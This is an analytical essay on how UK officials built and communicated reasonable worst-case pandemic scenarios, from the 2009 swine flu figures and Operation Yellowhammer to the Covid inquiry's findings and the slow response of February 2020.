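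Much of this defence is sound. Experts across the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. Wormald adds that many comparable European countries planned similarly. Influenza and other respiratory diseases spread by similar routes, so reducing contact between people should work against all of them. Some of the preparation carried over to Covid-19, including the emergency bill that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

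Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her unit did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. That is a fair objection to planning for dozens, but the gap could have been filled with one more scenario, in which health workers failed to contain a disease other than influenza.

Wormald also argues that officials did not underestimate the threat, because the influenza scenario had more hospital admissions and deaths than COVID-19 caused. This comparison is misleading because the scenario assumed that no measure would reduce the spread, while COVID-19's death toll came after lockdowns and, later, vaccines. A fair comparison would use the number of deaths COVID-19 would have caused if left to spread, which was never observed.

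Even if the influenza scenario really was worse than COVID-19, a country ready for it would not necessarily have been ready for COVID-19. Each event creates demands for things such as hospital beds, mortuary space, drugs, tests and contact tracers. Preparing for a scenario S also covers an event E only if S demands at least as much of every item as E does, or Sᵢ ≥ Eᵢ for every i. This is roughly true of mass casualties, because nearly all the demands grow with the number of injured people, but it fails for infectious disease, as the table shows.

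| Demand | Influenza scenario | Emerging disease scenario | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for the sick and dying | 820,000 deaths | 200 deaths | fewer deaths than in the influenza scenario, far more than 200 |
| Drugs ready at the start | antivirals, from the stockpile | none | none |
| Testing | samples, to follow the spread | a few hundred cases | mass testing |
| Contact tracing | no mass tracing | small numbers | mass tracing |
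| Isolation | voluntary, on government advice | specialist hospital beds | millions of people at home |

A planner who compares only deaths will conclude that the influenza scenario covers everything else. Combining the two scenarios doesn't help, because the last three demands of COVID-19 exceed anything in either column.

Infection without symptoms made the difference larger. The epidemiologist David Heymann told the Inquiry that people with SARS, MERS and most types of influenza generally have to be ill to pass them on (BBC News, 2023). SARS and MERS are much deadlier than COVID-19, but tracers can find most of the people who spread them by looking for the sick. Wormald accepts that the planning assumptions and exercises did not necessarily allow for a virus that spreads without symptoms, and that such a virus changes a country's needs for testing and for protective equipment outside hospitals.

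### Testing, tracing and isolation

The best test of the department's claim is what the country had ready in January 2020. The antivirals were useless because they worked only against influenza. Nobody can stockpile a drug for a disease that doesn't yet exist, so this was hardly a planning failure. But without a drug or a vaccine, the government had to find infected people and keep them away from others.

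The UK had no system for testing large numbers of people or tracing their contacts. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious disease, told the Inquiry that the agency never planned to carry out mass testing or tracing. For dangerous new diseases, it counted a few hundred cases as "large scale". The UK had set up contact tracing during the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, but only for a handful of patients. A programme created after Ebola to treat dangerous airborne diseases had four new centres in England, with eight beds between them.

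In February 2016, officials held Exercise Alice, a simulated outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and agreed on 12 actions. These included a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but never produced the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine.

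That September the department's board heard that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would cause "significant issues". Ministers had already put off a decision to pay for specialist quarantine facilities, and the department later paused its research into how East Asian countries isolated people. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to support people in isolation, did not learn until 2022 that Exercise Alice had taken place.

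South Korea and Taiwan had expanded their systems after MERS and SARS respectively, and they identified and isolated people with COVID-19 quickly. They had learned from serious outbreaks that the UK had been lucky to avoid, but their example shows that the preparation was possible and that other governments could have learned the same lessons. BBC News (2023) reported that Jeremy Hunt, health secretary for most of the decade before COVID-19, conceded to the Inquiry that the UK's neglect of other types of pandemic rested on a "wholly mistaken assumption".

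As for the 2011 strategy, the government did not adapt it when COVID-19 arrived but virtually abandoned it, according to Hallett.

Hancock argued that the decision to plan for deaths was a much bigger mistake than the choice of influenza over a coronavirus. The argument suits him, since he had been health secretary for 18 months without changing the strategy, but it has some merit. If planners had kept the influenza scenario and asked how to stop the first thousand cases from becoming a million, they would have wanted laboratories, tracers and places to isolate people, most of which would have been useful against COVID-19. If they had written a coronavirus scenario but still assumed that nothing could stop the spread, they would probably have bought more mortuary space. So one scenario can represent many if planners use it to build capabilities that don't depend on its details. The influenza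 scenario gave them little reason to do so because they had a drug for influenza. Without a drug, they would have found it harder to plan for a pandemic without thinking about how to prevent infections.

### Where assessment and strategy came apart

Officials did not base either scenario on what the country could do. They assumed that no countermeasure would work against influenza, and that contact tracing would work against the emerging disease, without showing that there were enough tracers for a fast-growing outbreak. Hallett suggests that planners identify a risk and build the capabilities to meet it, then recalculate the risk from the capabilities that exist. If officials had recalculated the emerging disease scenario from their actual tracing capacity, 200 deaths would have been hard to defend as a worst case.

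They also didn't assess the side effects of countermeasures, so nobody had considered beforehand what a lockdown might do to the economy. National output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had warned in July 2019 that the method didn't capture how one risk could make others worse. The 2019 influenza entry had only a short section on vulnerable groups, although a pandemic does the most harm where people are already poor or ill. Hallett's remedy for all five flaws includes assessing a wider range of scenarios.

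Ministers had already asked for something similar. In February 2017, after Exercise Cygnus, a sub-committee of the National Security Council agreed that officials should plan with scenarios describing the different characteristics a pandemic might have, and should consider more radical ways to control its spread. Two months later, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left both out of its work plan. The sub-committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the Cabinet Office had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Those lessons concerned influenza, the pandemic everyone had agreed to prepare for, so a third scenario might well have led to another unfinished plan.

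## How worst cases were taken for predictions

The government's only chance before COVID-19 to use a reasonable worst case in public during a real pandemic came in 2009, when swine flu, a new strain of influenza, reached the UK from Mexico. Officials published a figure that people soon repeated as a forecast. Similar confusion followed over a no-deal Brexit in 2019 and over England's second lockdown in 2020. In November 2025 the Covid inquiry criticised ministers for mixing up scenarios and forecasts. Three months later, the statistics regulator criticised the inquiry for overstating what a model had shown.

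### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

On 16 July 2009 Sir Liam Donaldson, then England's chief medical officer, told reporters that the health service was planning for up to 65,000 deaths, the largest of six possible totals. Officials had combined three rates of illness with two rates of death because nobody yet knew how easily the virus spread or how often it killed. Fergus Walsh, the BBC's medical correspondent, listed all six totals that night in *Time for concern, not panic* (2009).

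| Share of the population who fall ill | Deaths if 0.1% of them die | Deaths if 0.35% of them die |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 22,000 |
| 30% | 19,000 | 65,000 |

The totals imply a population of about 62 million, so the largest is 62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035, or about 65,000, which is 21 times the smallest. Walsh thought that figure "extraordinarily high" given what was happening around the world, and said headline writers would choose it anyway.

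The next day's Independent carried *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, by its health editor (Laurance, 2009). Below the headline, Laurance explained that the figure was a reasonable worst case and not a prediction, and quoted Donaldson as saying it was too early for "even ballpark figures". But he gave the range as 19,000 to 65,000. Both ends of that range assume that 30% of the population falls ill, so it left out the four totals that assumed fewer people would. The Times's website at first reported that "at least" 63,000 people would die, then changed the words to "up to".

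*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the independent review that the four UK health ministers commissioned from Dame Deirdre Hine, reports that the UK had 457 known deaths by 18 March 2010. The worst case was 142 times as high. Even the smallest of the six totals was nearly seven times as high, so the figures were poor scenarios as well as being misread by the public. Hine explains that many infected people had no symptoms and many others were already immune, so the modellers didn't know how many people had caught the virus and could not work out how often it killed.

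She also found that people "immediately" took the planning figures for predictions, although Donaldson had taken great care to say that they weren't. When officials cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths in September 2009, the BBC's *Swine flu death estimate lowered* began by reporting that "predictions" of 65,000 deaths were unlikely to come true. *H1N1 FLU BREAKING NEWS* (2009), from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that the British government had "predicted 65,000 fatalities in a worst-case-scenario". On the day Hine's review appeared, The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* described the warnings as having "proved far too pessimistic". That would be a fair criticism of a forecast, but a worst case is supposed to be worse than what usually happens.

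### A number with no probability beside it

Donaldson did not say how likely 65,000 deaths were, so his listeners had to guess. They had reason to take the figure seriously because it came from the chief medical officer. The phrase "reasonable worst case" pushed their guesses upwards, and the people Hine interviewed generally agreed that it suggests a reasonably likely event.

The true probability may have been tiny, because planners had taken the most pessimistic value for every rate and multiplied them together. The same plans allowed for 18 million people falling ill, 2% of them needing hospital treatment, and a quarter of those patients needing intensive care, a total of 90,000. If, for illustration, each of these three figures had a 1 in 10 chance of being that bad and they were independent, the chance of all three together would be 1 in 1,000. They were not fully independent, since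 a more severe virus would send more people to hospital and more of those to intensive care, but all three together were still much less likely than any one alone. About 10% of hospital patients actually needed intensive care. That difference by itself would cut the 90,000 to 36,000.

In July, officials probably had too little data to offer a probability or a forecast instead of the worst case, but by the autumn they could have done so. Hine reports that once the first wave had passed, modellers forecast the second very accurately, but the government never used their forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions. The worst case therefore remained the only official number, while people could see that the disease was mild in most cases. Hine feared that this gap between the official number and people's experience could have damaged the government's credibility.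 She wanted officials to publish their best estimates regularly, partly because a routine weekly number attracts little news coverage.

The planners Donaldson's figure was meant for used it properly. A check in August 2009 found that every region in England and Wales had plans for up to 65,000 deaths. Ministers also used the worst case when they ordered enough vaccine to give everyone two doses. Trials later showed that one dose was enough, and the government took delivery of just under 35 million of the 90 million doses it had ordered from the main supplier. Hine defends the order as insurance against a virus that might have become severe, and she is surely right that a mild outcome doesn't show the insurance was a waste. But she also noticed that governments short of information tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. She wanted ministers to decide deliberately whether to do that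 or to act on the most likely outcome and watch closely for signs that they were wrong.

Hine recommended that the health departments reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", but the government kept it. She also recommended that a working group review how officials calculated such scenarios and used them in public. In March 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reached a similar view. PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* reported the committee's conclusion that the figure had been useful to the health service but had led to sensationalised coverage. Hine had found most of the reporting responsible. Laurance's article fits both judgements, because its text was careful but its headline was alarming.

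### Operation Yellowhammer

Ten years later, people disagreed about whether a government document described a worst case at all. Operation Yellowhammer was the government's planning for a no-deal Brexit, in which the UK would leave the European Union without an agreement on trade and borders. On 18 August 2019 the Sunday Times published a leaked Yellowhammer document, in which officials wrote that the flow of lorries across the Channel could fall to between 40% and 60% of its usual level on the first day, and that the worst disruption might last up to three months. They also wrote that supplies of some fresh food "will decrease".

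Michael Gove, the minister in charge of no-deal planning, replied that this was a worst case, and that the government had done a great deal in the previous three weeks to speed up its preparations. MPs then voted to make the government release the document. The government did so on 11 September, under a title describing the contents as reasonable worst-case planning assumptions. Rosamund Urwin, one of the Sunday Times reporters, said her copy was headed "base scenario".

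A base scenario is normally the course of events planners start from, and often the one they expect. On that reading, the government expected Channel traffic to fall by about half, whereas Gove's reading was that it expected something better and was preparing for trouble. Both sides quoted the same sentences, which could not settle the matter because officials had given no probability for the lorry figure and had written about food in the plain future tense. A planner who knows that the whole document is a worst case will read "will decrease" as "will decrease in this scenario". The heading qualifies every line beneath it, so a line quoted without the heading reads as a forecast.

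Both headings may have been honest. Officials may have used "base" to mean the common assumptions that every department should plan from. Changing the heading between versions would then have seemed minor to them, although for an outsider it changed the meaning of the whole document. If they had written that there was, say, a 10% chance of lorry traffic falling that far, the heading would hardly have mattered.

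The figures were never tested, because the UK left on 31 January 2020 with a withdrawal agreement and a transition period that kept trade much as it was. Opponents of no deal had treated the document as a forecast, but the affair also showed that the worst-case label can be used to play down a danger. Ministers answered that the document was "only" a worst case, as if that meant nobody needed to worry.

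### Forecasts and scenarios in the Covid inquiry

By 2020 the modellers were well aware of the problem. SPI-M-O, the group of epidemic modellers that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis, wrote explanatory papers for ministers, and its co-chair briefed journalists. Ministers still "failed to grasp" the difference between a forecast and a scenario, according to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*.

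A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Whitty told the Inquiry that the scenarios were "not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions". Even Hallett's definition of a reasonable worst-case scenario calls it a prediction of the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures.

Part of the difficulty was mathematical. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". An epidemic that kills 250 people a day and doubles every two weeks will, if nothing changes, kill 4,000 a day after eight weeks (250 × 2⁴). Someone who doesn't understand this will find the larger number absurd or terrifying, and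 won't ask what assumptions produced it.

Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish Government's Covid advisory group, told the Inquiry that governments often prefer a single best prediction. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, said that politicians often asked modellers about things "way beyond the scope of any model".

### The second lockdown

In the autumn of 2020 modellers drafted reasonable worst-case scenarios for the winter, and the government used them as part of its public case for a second lockdown. At a televised press conference on 31 October, Vallance showed curves of possible winter deaths in England without new restrictions. The highest peaked at about 4,000 a day, several times the spring peak. Johnson said that unless the government acted, deaths could reach several thousand a day.

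Johnson's sentence correctly put its condition first. People soon forgot the condition, but they remembered and argued about "4,000 deaths a day". The lockdown ran from 5 November to 2 December. Deaths stayed in the hundreds a day for the rest of the year, then passed 1,000 a day in January 2021, after a more contagious variant had spread, but never came near 4,000.

Hallett records that newspapers and some politicians heavily criticised the SPI-M-O modellers when events did not match their supposed predictions. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told her that critics portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". The modellers took most of the blame, although ministers had chosen to use the drafts in public.

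Some of the criticism was justified. The curve that reached 4,000 was several weeks old, its makers had already produced a lower one, and by 31 October it was well above the deaths hospitals were reporting. A scenario that already overstates current deaths is a bad guide to the winter, whatever it assumes about policy.

Ministers could reasonably use scenarios to persuade people, because justifying a lockdown requires describing what would happen without one, and any such description is a scenario. But a reasonable worst case is a tool for deciding how many beds and mortuary places to prepare. To decide on a lockdown, ministers needed to compare the likely winter with and without one, and weigh the difference against the harm the lockdown would do. Suppose that deaths would probably have reached 1,500 a day without a lockdown and 4,000 in the worst case, and that a lockdown would hold them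 at 500. The lockdown would prevent 3,500 deaths a day compared with the worst case, but 1,000 compared with the likely case. Preventing 1,000 deaths a day might still be ample reason to act, and an argument based on that figure would have held even if deaths had not reached 4,000.

The philosophers Richard Bradley and Joe Roussos make a related objection in *Following the Science*. They argue that a reasonable worst case directs too much attention to a single scenario and leaves out information that decision-makers need. In this instance the worst case did belong in the discussion, since a government would reasonably pay a lot to keep hospitals from collapsing, but it should have been presented alongside the likely case instead of replacing it.

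From January 2021, SPI-M-O's co-chair regularly attended meetings of the government's Covid taskforce to answer questions about models, and two modellers joined the taskforce part-time. Hallett wants the governments to train decision-makers in the basic ideas of modelling, much as Hine recommended in 2010.

### When countermeasures work

The critics of 2020 compared a scenario without a lockdown with a winter that had one. If a government shows people a frightening scenario, then acts and averts it, the recorded deaths will be far below the scenario, and the scenario will look like a failed prediction. The difference has two parts:

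scenario − recorded deaths = (scenario − deaths without action) + (deaths without action − recorded deaths)

The first bracket is the scenario's error and the second is the number of lives the action saved. We can observe the total on the left but not the deaths that would have happened without action, so we can't tell from the total alone how much of it was error.

Critics can attribute the whole difference between a worst case and the outcome to bad modelling, and officials can attribute all of it to their own good decisions. Sometimes other facts help explain the difference. In the swine flu pandemic it was about 64,500 deaths, and antiviral drugs and vaccination would have had to prevent nearly all of them to account for it. Vaccination began only on 21 October 2009, and eight days later the total was still 137 deaths. The better explanation is Hine's, that the virus was much milder than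 planners had expected.

For the winter of 2020, it is harder to tell how much of the gap between scenario and outcome was due to the lockdown, because lockdowns clearly do reduce infections. One fair test is to compare the scenario with deaths in the first few weeks. People who die of COVID-19 have usually been infected for several weeks, so a lockdown that began on 5 November could have had little effect on deaths before late November. Until then, a scenario with no lockdown should match events about as well as a forecast would. The curve that reached 4,000 deaths a day failed this test, which is better evidence against it than the low number of deaths at Christmas.

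People also change their behaviour without being ordered to. Modellers usually assume that behaviour stays constant unless the government intervenes, and Ferguson told the Inquiry that few of them try to predict such changes. But frightened people stay at home, and a widely publicised worst case helps to frighten them. The warning can therefore help to reduce infections before any countermeasure begins, which makes the worst case look wrong.

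### The inquiry's own 23,000 deaths

Estimating what a countermeasure achieved requires modelling what would have happened without it, or with it at another time. Hallett's inquiry relied on such modelling for the first lockdown. In the executive summary of its November 2025 report, it stated that modelling "has established" that if a mandatory lockdown had been imposed on or immediately after 16 March 2020, deaths in England up to 1 July "would have been reduced by 48%", or about 23,000. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and an academic paper, and the inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the modelled deaths from the recorded ones.

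The 48% figure is a scenario in Hallett's sense, an answer to a "what if" question about the past, rather than a worst case. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, raised two problems with it in a letter to the inquiry dated 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The first was that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the figure and could mislead the public. Modellers can put an interval around such an estimate, but it also depends on assumptions whose uncertainty no interval captures.

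His other point concerned the condition. He had checked with Ferguson what the model assumed, and it was not what the executive summary described.

| | Voluntary measures begin | Mandatory lockdown begins |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
| What the executive summary described | not mentioned | 16 March |
| What the model assumed | 9 March | 16 March |

The voluntary measures included advice to work from home and avoid unnecessary contact. In the modelled version, people started reducing their contacts a week earlier than they did, and the lockdown followed. If only the lockdown had been moved earlier, the virus would still have spread freely between 9 and 16 March, so the change would presumably have prevented fewer than 23,000 deaths. Humpherson did not estimate how many fewer. He accepted that the paper had not spelled out the assumption, and said he was not questioning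 the inquiry's conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdowns.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded that "established" was "too definitive". He said the word was introduced when the inquiry condensed an 800-page report into a short summary, and that the main text says it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths. He also said Hallett's finding rested on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses that a mandatory lockdown should have come a week earlier and would have saved many thousands of lives. The inquiry has since introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries.

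The reply deals well with the wording, and it is fair to say that the case for an earlier lockdown never depended on one model. It deals less well with the assumption about voluntary measures. Connah wrote that the paper had not made this assumption clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position", because the main report explains that all such modelling is uncertain. But the inquiry had used the number to answer the wrong question, and adding "estimated" or "could have" does not correct that. A reader could accept every caveat about uncertainty and still think the 23,000 measured the effect of moving the lockdown alone.

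Connah promised to publish his letter alongside the report on the inquiry's website, so that later readers would know about the problem. By then the 23,000 figure had been in the press for three months.

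## How a known worst case failed to prompt action in early 2020

In 2009 newspapers mistook a worst case for a prediction. In early 2020 the UK's governments seem to have made the opposite mistake, by continuing to call a disastrous pandemic the worst case after it had become likely. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publishing her findings in November 2025, Hallett says all four governments knew that up to 80% of the population could catch the virus in the reasonable worst case. They still failed to respond with any urgency, and she calls February 2020 "a lost month". Lord Sedwill, who was then cabinet secretary (the country's most senior civil servant) and national security adviser, told the Inquiry that the government had thought too much about how likely the worst case was, and too little about what was likely to happen.

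It matters which of them is right, because if ministers understood the danger but dithered, a better description of the risk would have done little good.

### From the first warnings to the lockdown

Most of the dates below come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's (2023) transcript of Sedwill's evidence. COBR is the committee in which ministers and officials meet during an emergency.

| Date in 2020 | What advisers and officials said | What the government did |
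|---|---|---|
| 21 to 24 January | Vallance told Sedwill about the virus | SAGE met on 22 January and ministers met in COBR on 24 January |
| 29 January | Whitty told COBR that the virus would either stay in China or cause something like a pandemic that reached the UK | Whitty asked modellers how to delay an epidemic |
| 31 January | Cabinet heard that the worst case had about a 1 in 10 chance | Officials concentrated on travel restrictions |
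| 4 February | Johnson's chief adviser spoke of 600,000 deaths | Johnson received a "short update" on the virus and stressed public confidence |
| 6 February | Advisers still rated the worst case as unlikely | Johnson warned Cabinet against overreacting |
| 28 February | Katharine Hammond told Johnson that a pandemic looked increasingly likely and that 80% might catch the virus in the worst case | Officials kept trying to contain the few known cases and reassure the public |
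| 3 March | | The government published its plan to "contain, delay, mitigate" |
| 13 March | Advisers realised that there were several times as many cases as they had thought | |
| 16 March | | Ministers advised people to avoid contact with others |
| 23 March | | Ministers ordered a lockdown |

Even the first COBR meeting was delayed. When the health department asked for one, Sedwill hesitated because he suspected the department wanted publicity and because news of the meeting might alarm people. He agreed two days later, after Hammond, the head of the emergency-planning unit, advised him that several departments needed to be involved. The delay made little difference, but the wish to keep people calm lasted well into February. Johnson told his Cabinet on 6 February that "confidence was also contagious". He added that political overreaction often did more economic damage than the original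 problem, as he believed it had with mad cow disease.

From 14 to 24 February, no note or email about the virus reached Johnson, according to evidence that lead counsel put to Sedwill. Counsel also said that COBR did not meet on the virus in that time, but this appears to be a mistake, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has released the minutes of a COBR meeting that Hancock chaired on 18 February. The committee was therefore still working, but Johnson apparently received nothing from it in writing. Sedwill said he would have expected the work to continue through the parliamentary recess.

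### What the other three governments knew

The separate governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast are responsible for health, and each has its own chief medical officer. Their representatives joined the COBR meeting of 29 January by telephone, so they could have heard Whitty describe the two possibilities.

The record is clearest for Northern Ireland. The titles of documents released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that an emergency-planning official briefed the offices of the first and deputy first ministers on 30 January, the day after that meeting. The same department, the Executive Office, had a briefing dated 17 February on the reasonable worst case. The title doesn't show which figures the briefing contained, but somebody in Belfast was writing about the worst case 11 days before Hammond's paper went to Johnson.

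Hallett does not say in her statement when each government learned of the 80% figure, so a reader of the statement can't tell whether ministers in Scotland and Wales had all of February to act or only the last few days. This affects how harshly to judge them, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* also criticises the three devolved governments for relying too much on London to lead.

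The Scottish and Northern Irish governments' own scientific advice was patchy at the start. Hallett found that Scotland's chief scientist for health, David Crossman, played no part in the response until March 2020. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer was an official of the health department. Hallett thinks that medical advice independent of any department might have helped the rest of the government understand earlier what was coming.

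### A worst case of 100,000 to 820,000 deaths

Anyone with the 80% figure could work out the death toll it implied. The UK had about 67 million people, and lead counsel said the government knew by early February that the virus was likely to kill around 1% of those it infected:

67,000,000 × 0.80 × 0.01 = 536,000

Officials were using very different figures for possible deaths. After Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, spoke of 600,000 deaths on 4 February, Sedwill complained to Wormald that this was "twice the number I was given yesterday" and that "stupid decisions" had almost followed. Wormald replied that Whitty's reasonable worst case was between 100,000 and 300,000 excess deaths, as Mathers (2023) reported. The classified assessment gave a figure of 820,000 deaths for influenza.

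These figures can't all describe the same scenario. If 80% of the population caught the virus and 100,000 to 300,000 people died, the fatality rate would be between 0.2% and 0.6%, well below the 1% that counsel mentioned. Whitty must have assumed a milder virus or far fewer infections. The COBR minutes of 5 February recorded a fatality rate of "2-3 per cent" without specifying whether it applied to everyone infected or only to diagnosed patients. A minister who applied it to 80% of the population would have calculated 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths.

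Sedwill told the Inquiry that he had not done the arithmetic himself and would have distrusted almost any number that he had not seen properly analysed. That was sensible for a cabinet secretary, but he also said that whether the figure was 300,000 or 600,000 deaths would not have changed any substantive decision about the virus, because both called for extraordinary measures. If so, the debate should have been about how likely a death toll on that scale was.

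### One chance in five

Ministers had an estimate of how likely the worst case was. Sedwill recalled it as about 1 in 10 in late January and early February, and by the end of February Vallance was giving Hancock a figure of about 1 in 5.

Sedwill described two strands of work that month. COBR, under Hancock, planned for the worst case in the background, while Cabinet heard about the current situation and how likely the UK was to suffer badly. Ministers who attended only Cabinet therefore heard that the worst case was unlikely and that plans were in place in case it happened.

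Lead counsel suggested to Sedwill that the government had focused on how likely the worst case was instead of on what Whitty had said on 29 January would happen. Sedwill called this "a fair summary". Markson (2023), in *Sedwill*, reported the criticism as Sedwill's own, though the wording was largely counsel's. But Sedwill later agreed with Hallett, in his own words, that there had been "too much focus, including in the briefings to Cabinet, on the reasonable worst case". He would have preferred experts to tell ministers what they thought would happen.

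Hallett had interrupted to ask why nobody discussed the cases just short of the worst. If the worst case was 800,000 deaths, she said, a bad case could be 500,000. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance of 536,000 deaths, a 40% chance of 200,000 and a 40% chance of 10,000. An adviser who told ministers only that the worst case had a 20% chance would be telling the truth, but leaving out the 60% chance of at least 200,000 deaths. Sedwill thought ministers would have reacted differently if their briefings had described a much more likely outcome with a quarter of the worst-case deaths.

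The 1 in 5 figure had another weakness. Sedwill accepted that by 28 February the scientific advice was that the virus would spread through the population, since nobody was immune. But he disagreed with counsel's argument that Hammond's "worst case" by then described what was going to happen. He said the number of deaths would depend on the policy response, and that the virus was far more dangerous to the old, killing 8% or more of infected people over 80.

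He did not say whether the 1 in 5 allowed for that response. If advisers assumed that the government would step in, they would have rated the worst case as unlikely, and ministers could then have taken the low probability as a reason not to step in. To avoid this circular reasoning, advisers would have had to give two probabilities, one with countermeasures and one without.

### What the advisers thought

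Some scientists were alarmed long before the official probability rose. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that around 8 January he received a report from Wuhan's health authority that seemed to him to contain evidence that a pandemic was under way. Whitty wrote to John Edmunds and Neil Ferguson to ask what could delay an epidemic, and on 29 January Edmunds answered that the virus was apparently spreading too fast for contact tracing and isolation to buy much time. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry it was clear as early as February that the health service would be overwhelmed.

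An overwhelmed health service is close to what most people would mean by the worst case. Medley's evidence is hard to reconcile with a 1 in 5 chance, unless he and the officials who produced that number had different events in mind. He may also have remembered his February views as firmer than they were, as witnesses do after a disaster.

Medley said that civil servants would have been aware of the concern about the health service, but this does not establish whether they told ministers. Whitty said he had warned that there might be 100,000 to 300,000 deaths. That warning did not include a probability, and ministers had only the official estimate of how likely such an outcome was. Sedwill's account suggests that nobody told Cabinet in February that the worst case had become the likely one.

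The way SAGE worked may have contributed. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, explains that SAGE's scientists had hours to agree a common view. Officials then wrote it up in minutes that were supposed to record how certain the scientists were. Asked by counsel whether this process could exclude significant minority opinions, Wainwright answered "Potentially", but said officials tried to reflect differences of interpretation. A few very worried members could therefore have had little effect on the official estimate, though this is inferred from the procedure and none of these witnesses described it happening.

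### How a probability should move

The standard way to update the odds in favour of an event when news arrives is to multiply them by how many times likelier the news would be if the event were coming than if it weren't.

In an invented example, advisers begin with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an epidemic as bad as their worst case is coming. Doctors in another country then discover a large outbreak, which the advisers judge to be five times as likely if the worst case is coming. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. A week later, hospitals at home find patients who have neither travelled nor met anyone who has. If this is four times as likely under the worst case, the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or about 69%.

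| Briefing | Odds for and against | Probability | Usual name for the scenario | What ministers need to hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 1 to 9 | 10% | Reasonable worst case | Unlikely, but prepare |
| After the outbreak abroad | 5 to 9 | 36% | Reasonable worst case | More than one chance in three |
| After the cases at home | 20 to 9 | 69% | Reasonable worst case | This is now what we expect |

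The second multiplier must reflect only the evidence that cases at home add to the news from abroad. If the advisers already expected such cases from the news of the foreign outbreak, a multiplier of four is too high and the final probability should be lower.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find how much weight advisers gave the evidence. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, which multiplies them by only 2.25. If Sedwill remembered the figures correctly, everything advisers learned in February counted for less than half as much as the single foreign outbreak in the example. They may have had good reasons for giving it so little weight. News that a virus is spreading abroad is strong evidence that a pandemic is coming, but weaker evidence that it will be as deadly as the worst case. Officials also knew of only 19 cases in the UK on 28 February, although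 Sedwill believes there were about four times as many.

A reasonable worst case can also be probable, so officials could accurately keep the name when the scenario's probability was 69%, even though most listeners would take "worst case" to mean something unlikely. By then the planners should also be looking for a new worst case, because if they expect the old one, they are no longer preparing for anything worse than they expect.

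Suppose a minister must decide whether to close certain businesses. Closing them would cost £30 billion and would prevent £100 billion of harm if the worst case came, but none otherwise. Closure is worthwhile once the probability of the worst case passes 30%, which in the example happens after the foreign outbreak. If all three briefings keep the old name, "the reasonable worst case", and give no probability, the minister has no sign that the right decision has changed.

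### Why so little happened at 1 in 10

Sedwill's explanation works best for disruptive measures. A government that saw a 1 in 10 chance of disaster could reasonably hesitate to close schools or order people to stay at home. But a 1 in 10 chance of 536,000 deaths averages out at 53,600 deaths, which would justify a great deal of inexpensive preparation even if ministers thought the worst case unlikely.

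Some of that preparation would have taken little more than officials' time. According to Hallett's statement, the governments should have worked out from the start how to impose strict restrictions and how to lift them. They had not done so when the lockdown began. In mid to late March, officials hurriedly wrote the plan to shield medically vulnerable people. Sedwill had presumed in February that the preparations already included such a plan. He told the Inquiry that he and Cabinet should have questioned the plans more carefully.

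The existing plans were mainly for coping with a pandemic rather than stopping one, and Sedwill argued that by February it was too late to build the border controls and large-scale contact tracing that some East Asian countries had. That may be true of a system as good as South Korea's, but it is a weaker excuse for not discussing the problem. He agreed that the highest levels of government had not debated their lack of any means to stop the virus, and said he would not have encouraged such a debate.

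This evidence favours Hallett's finding. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, also quotes her report as describing the advice on the 80% figure as "clear". But the word "knew" needs qualifying. The Inquiry's summary describes an early response that lacked both information and urgency. Decision-makers knew how bad a pandemic could be, but with little testing they did not realise how far the virus had already spread in the UK, and the health department gave them misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was.

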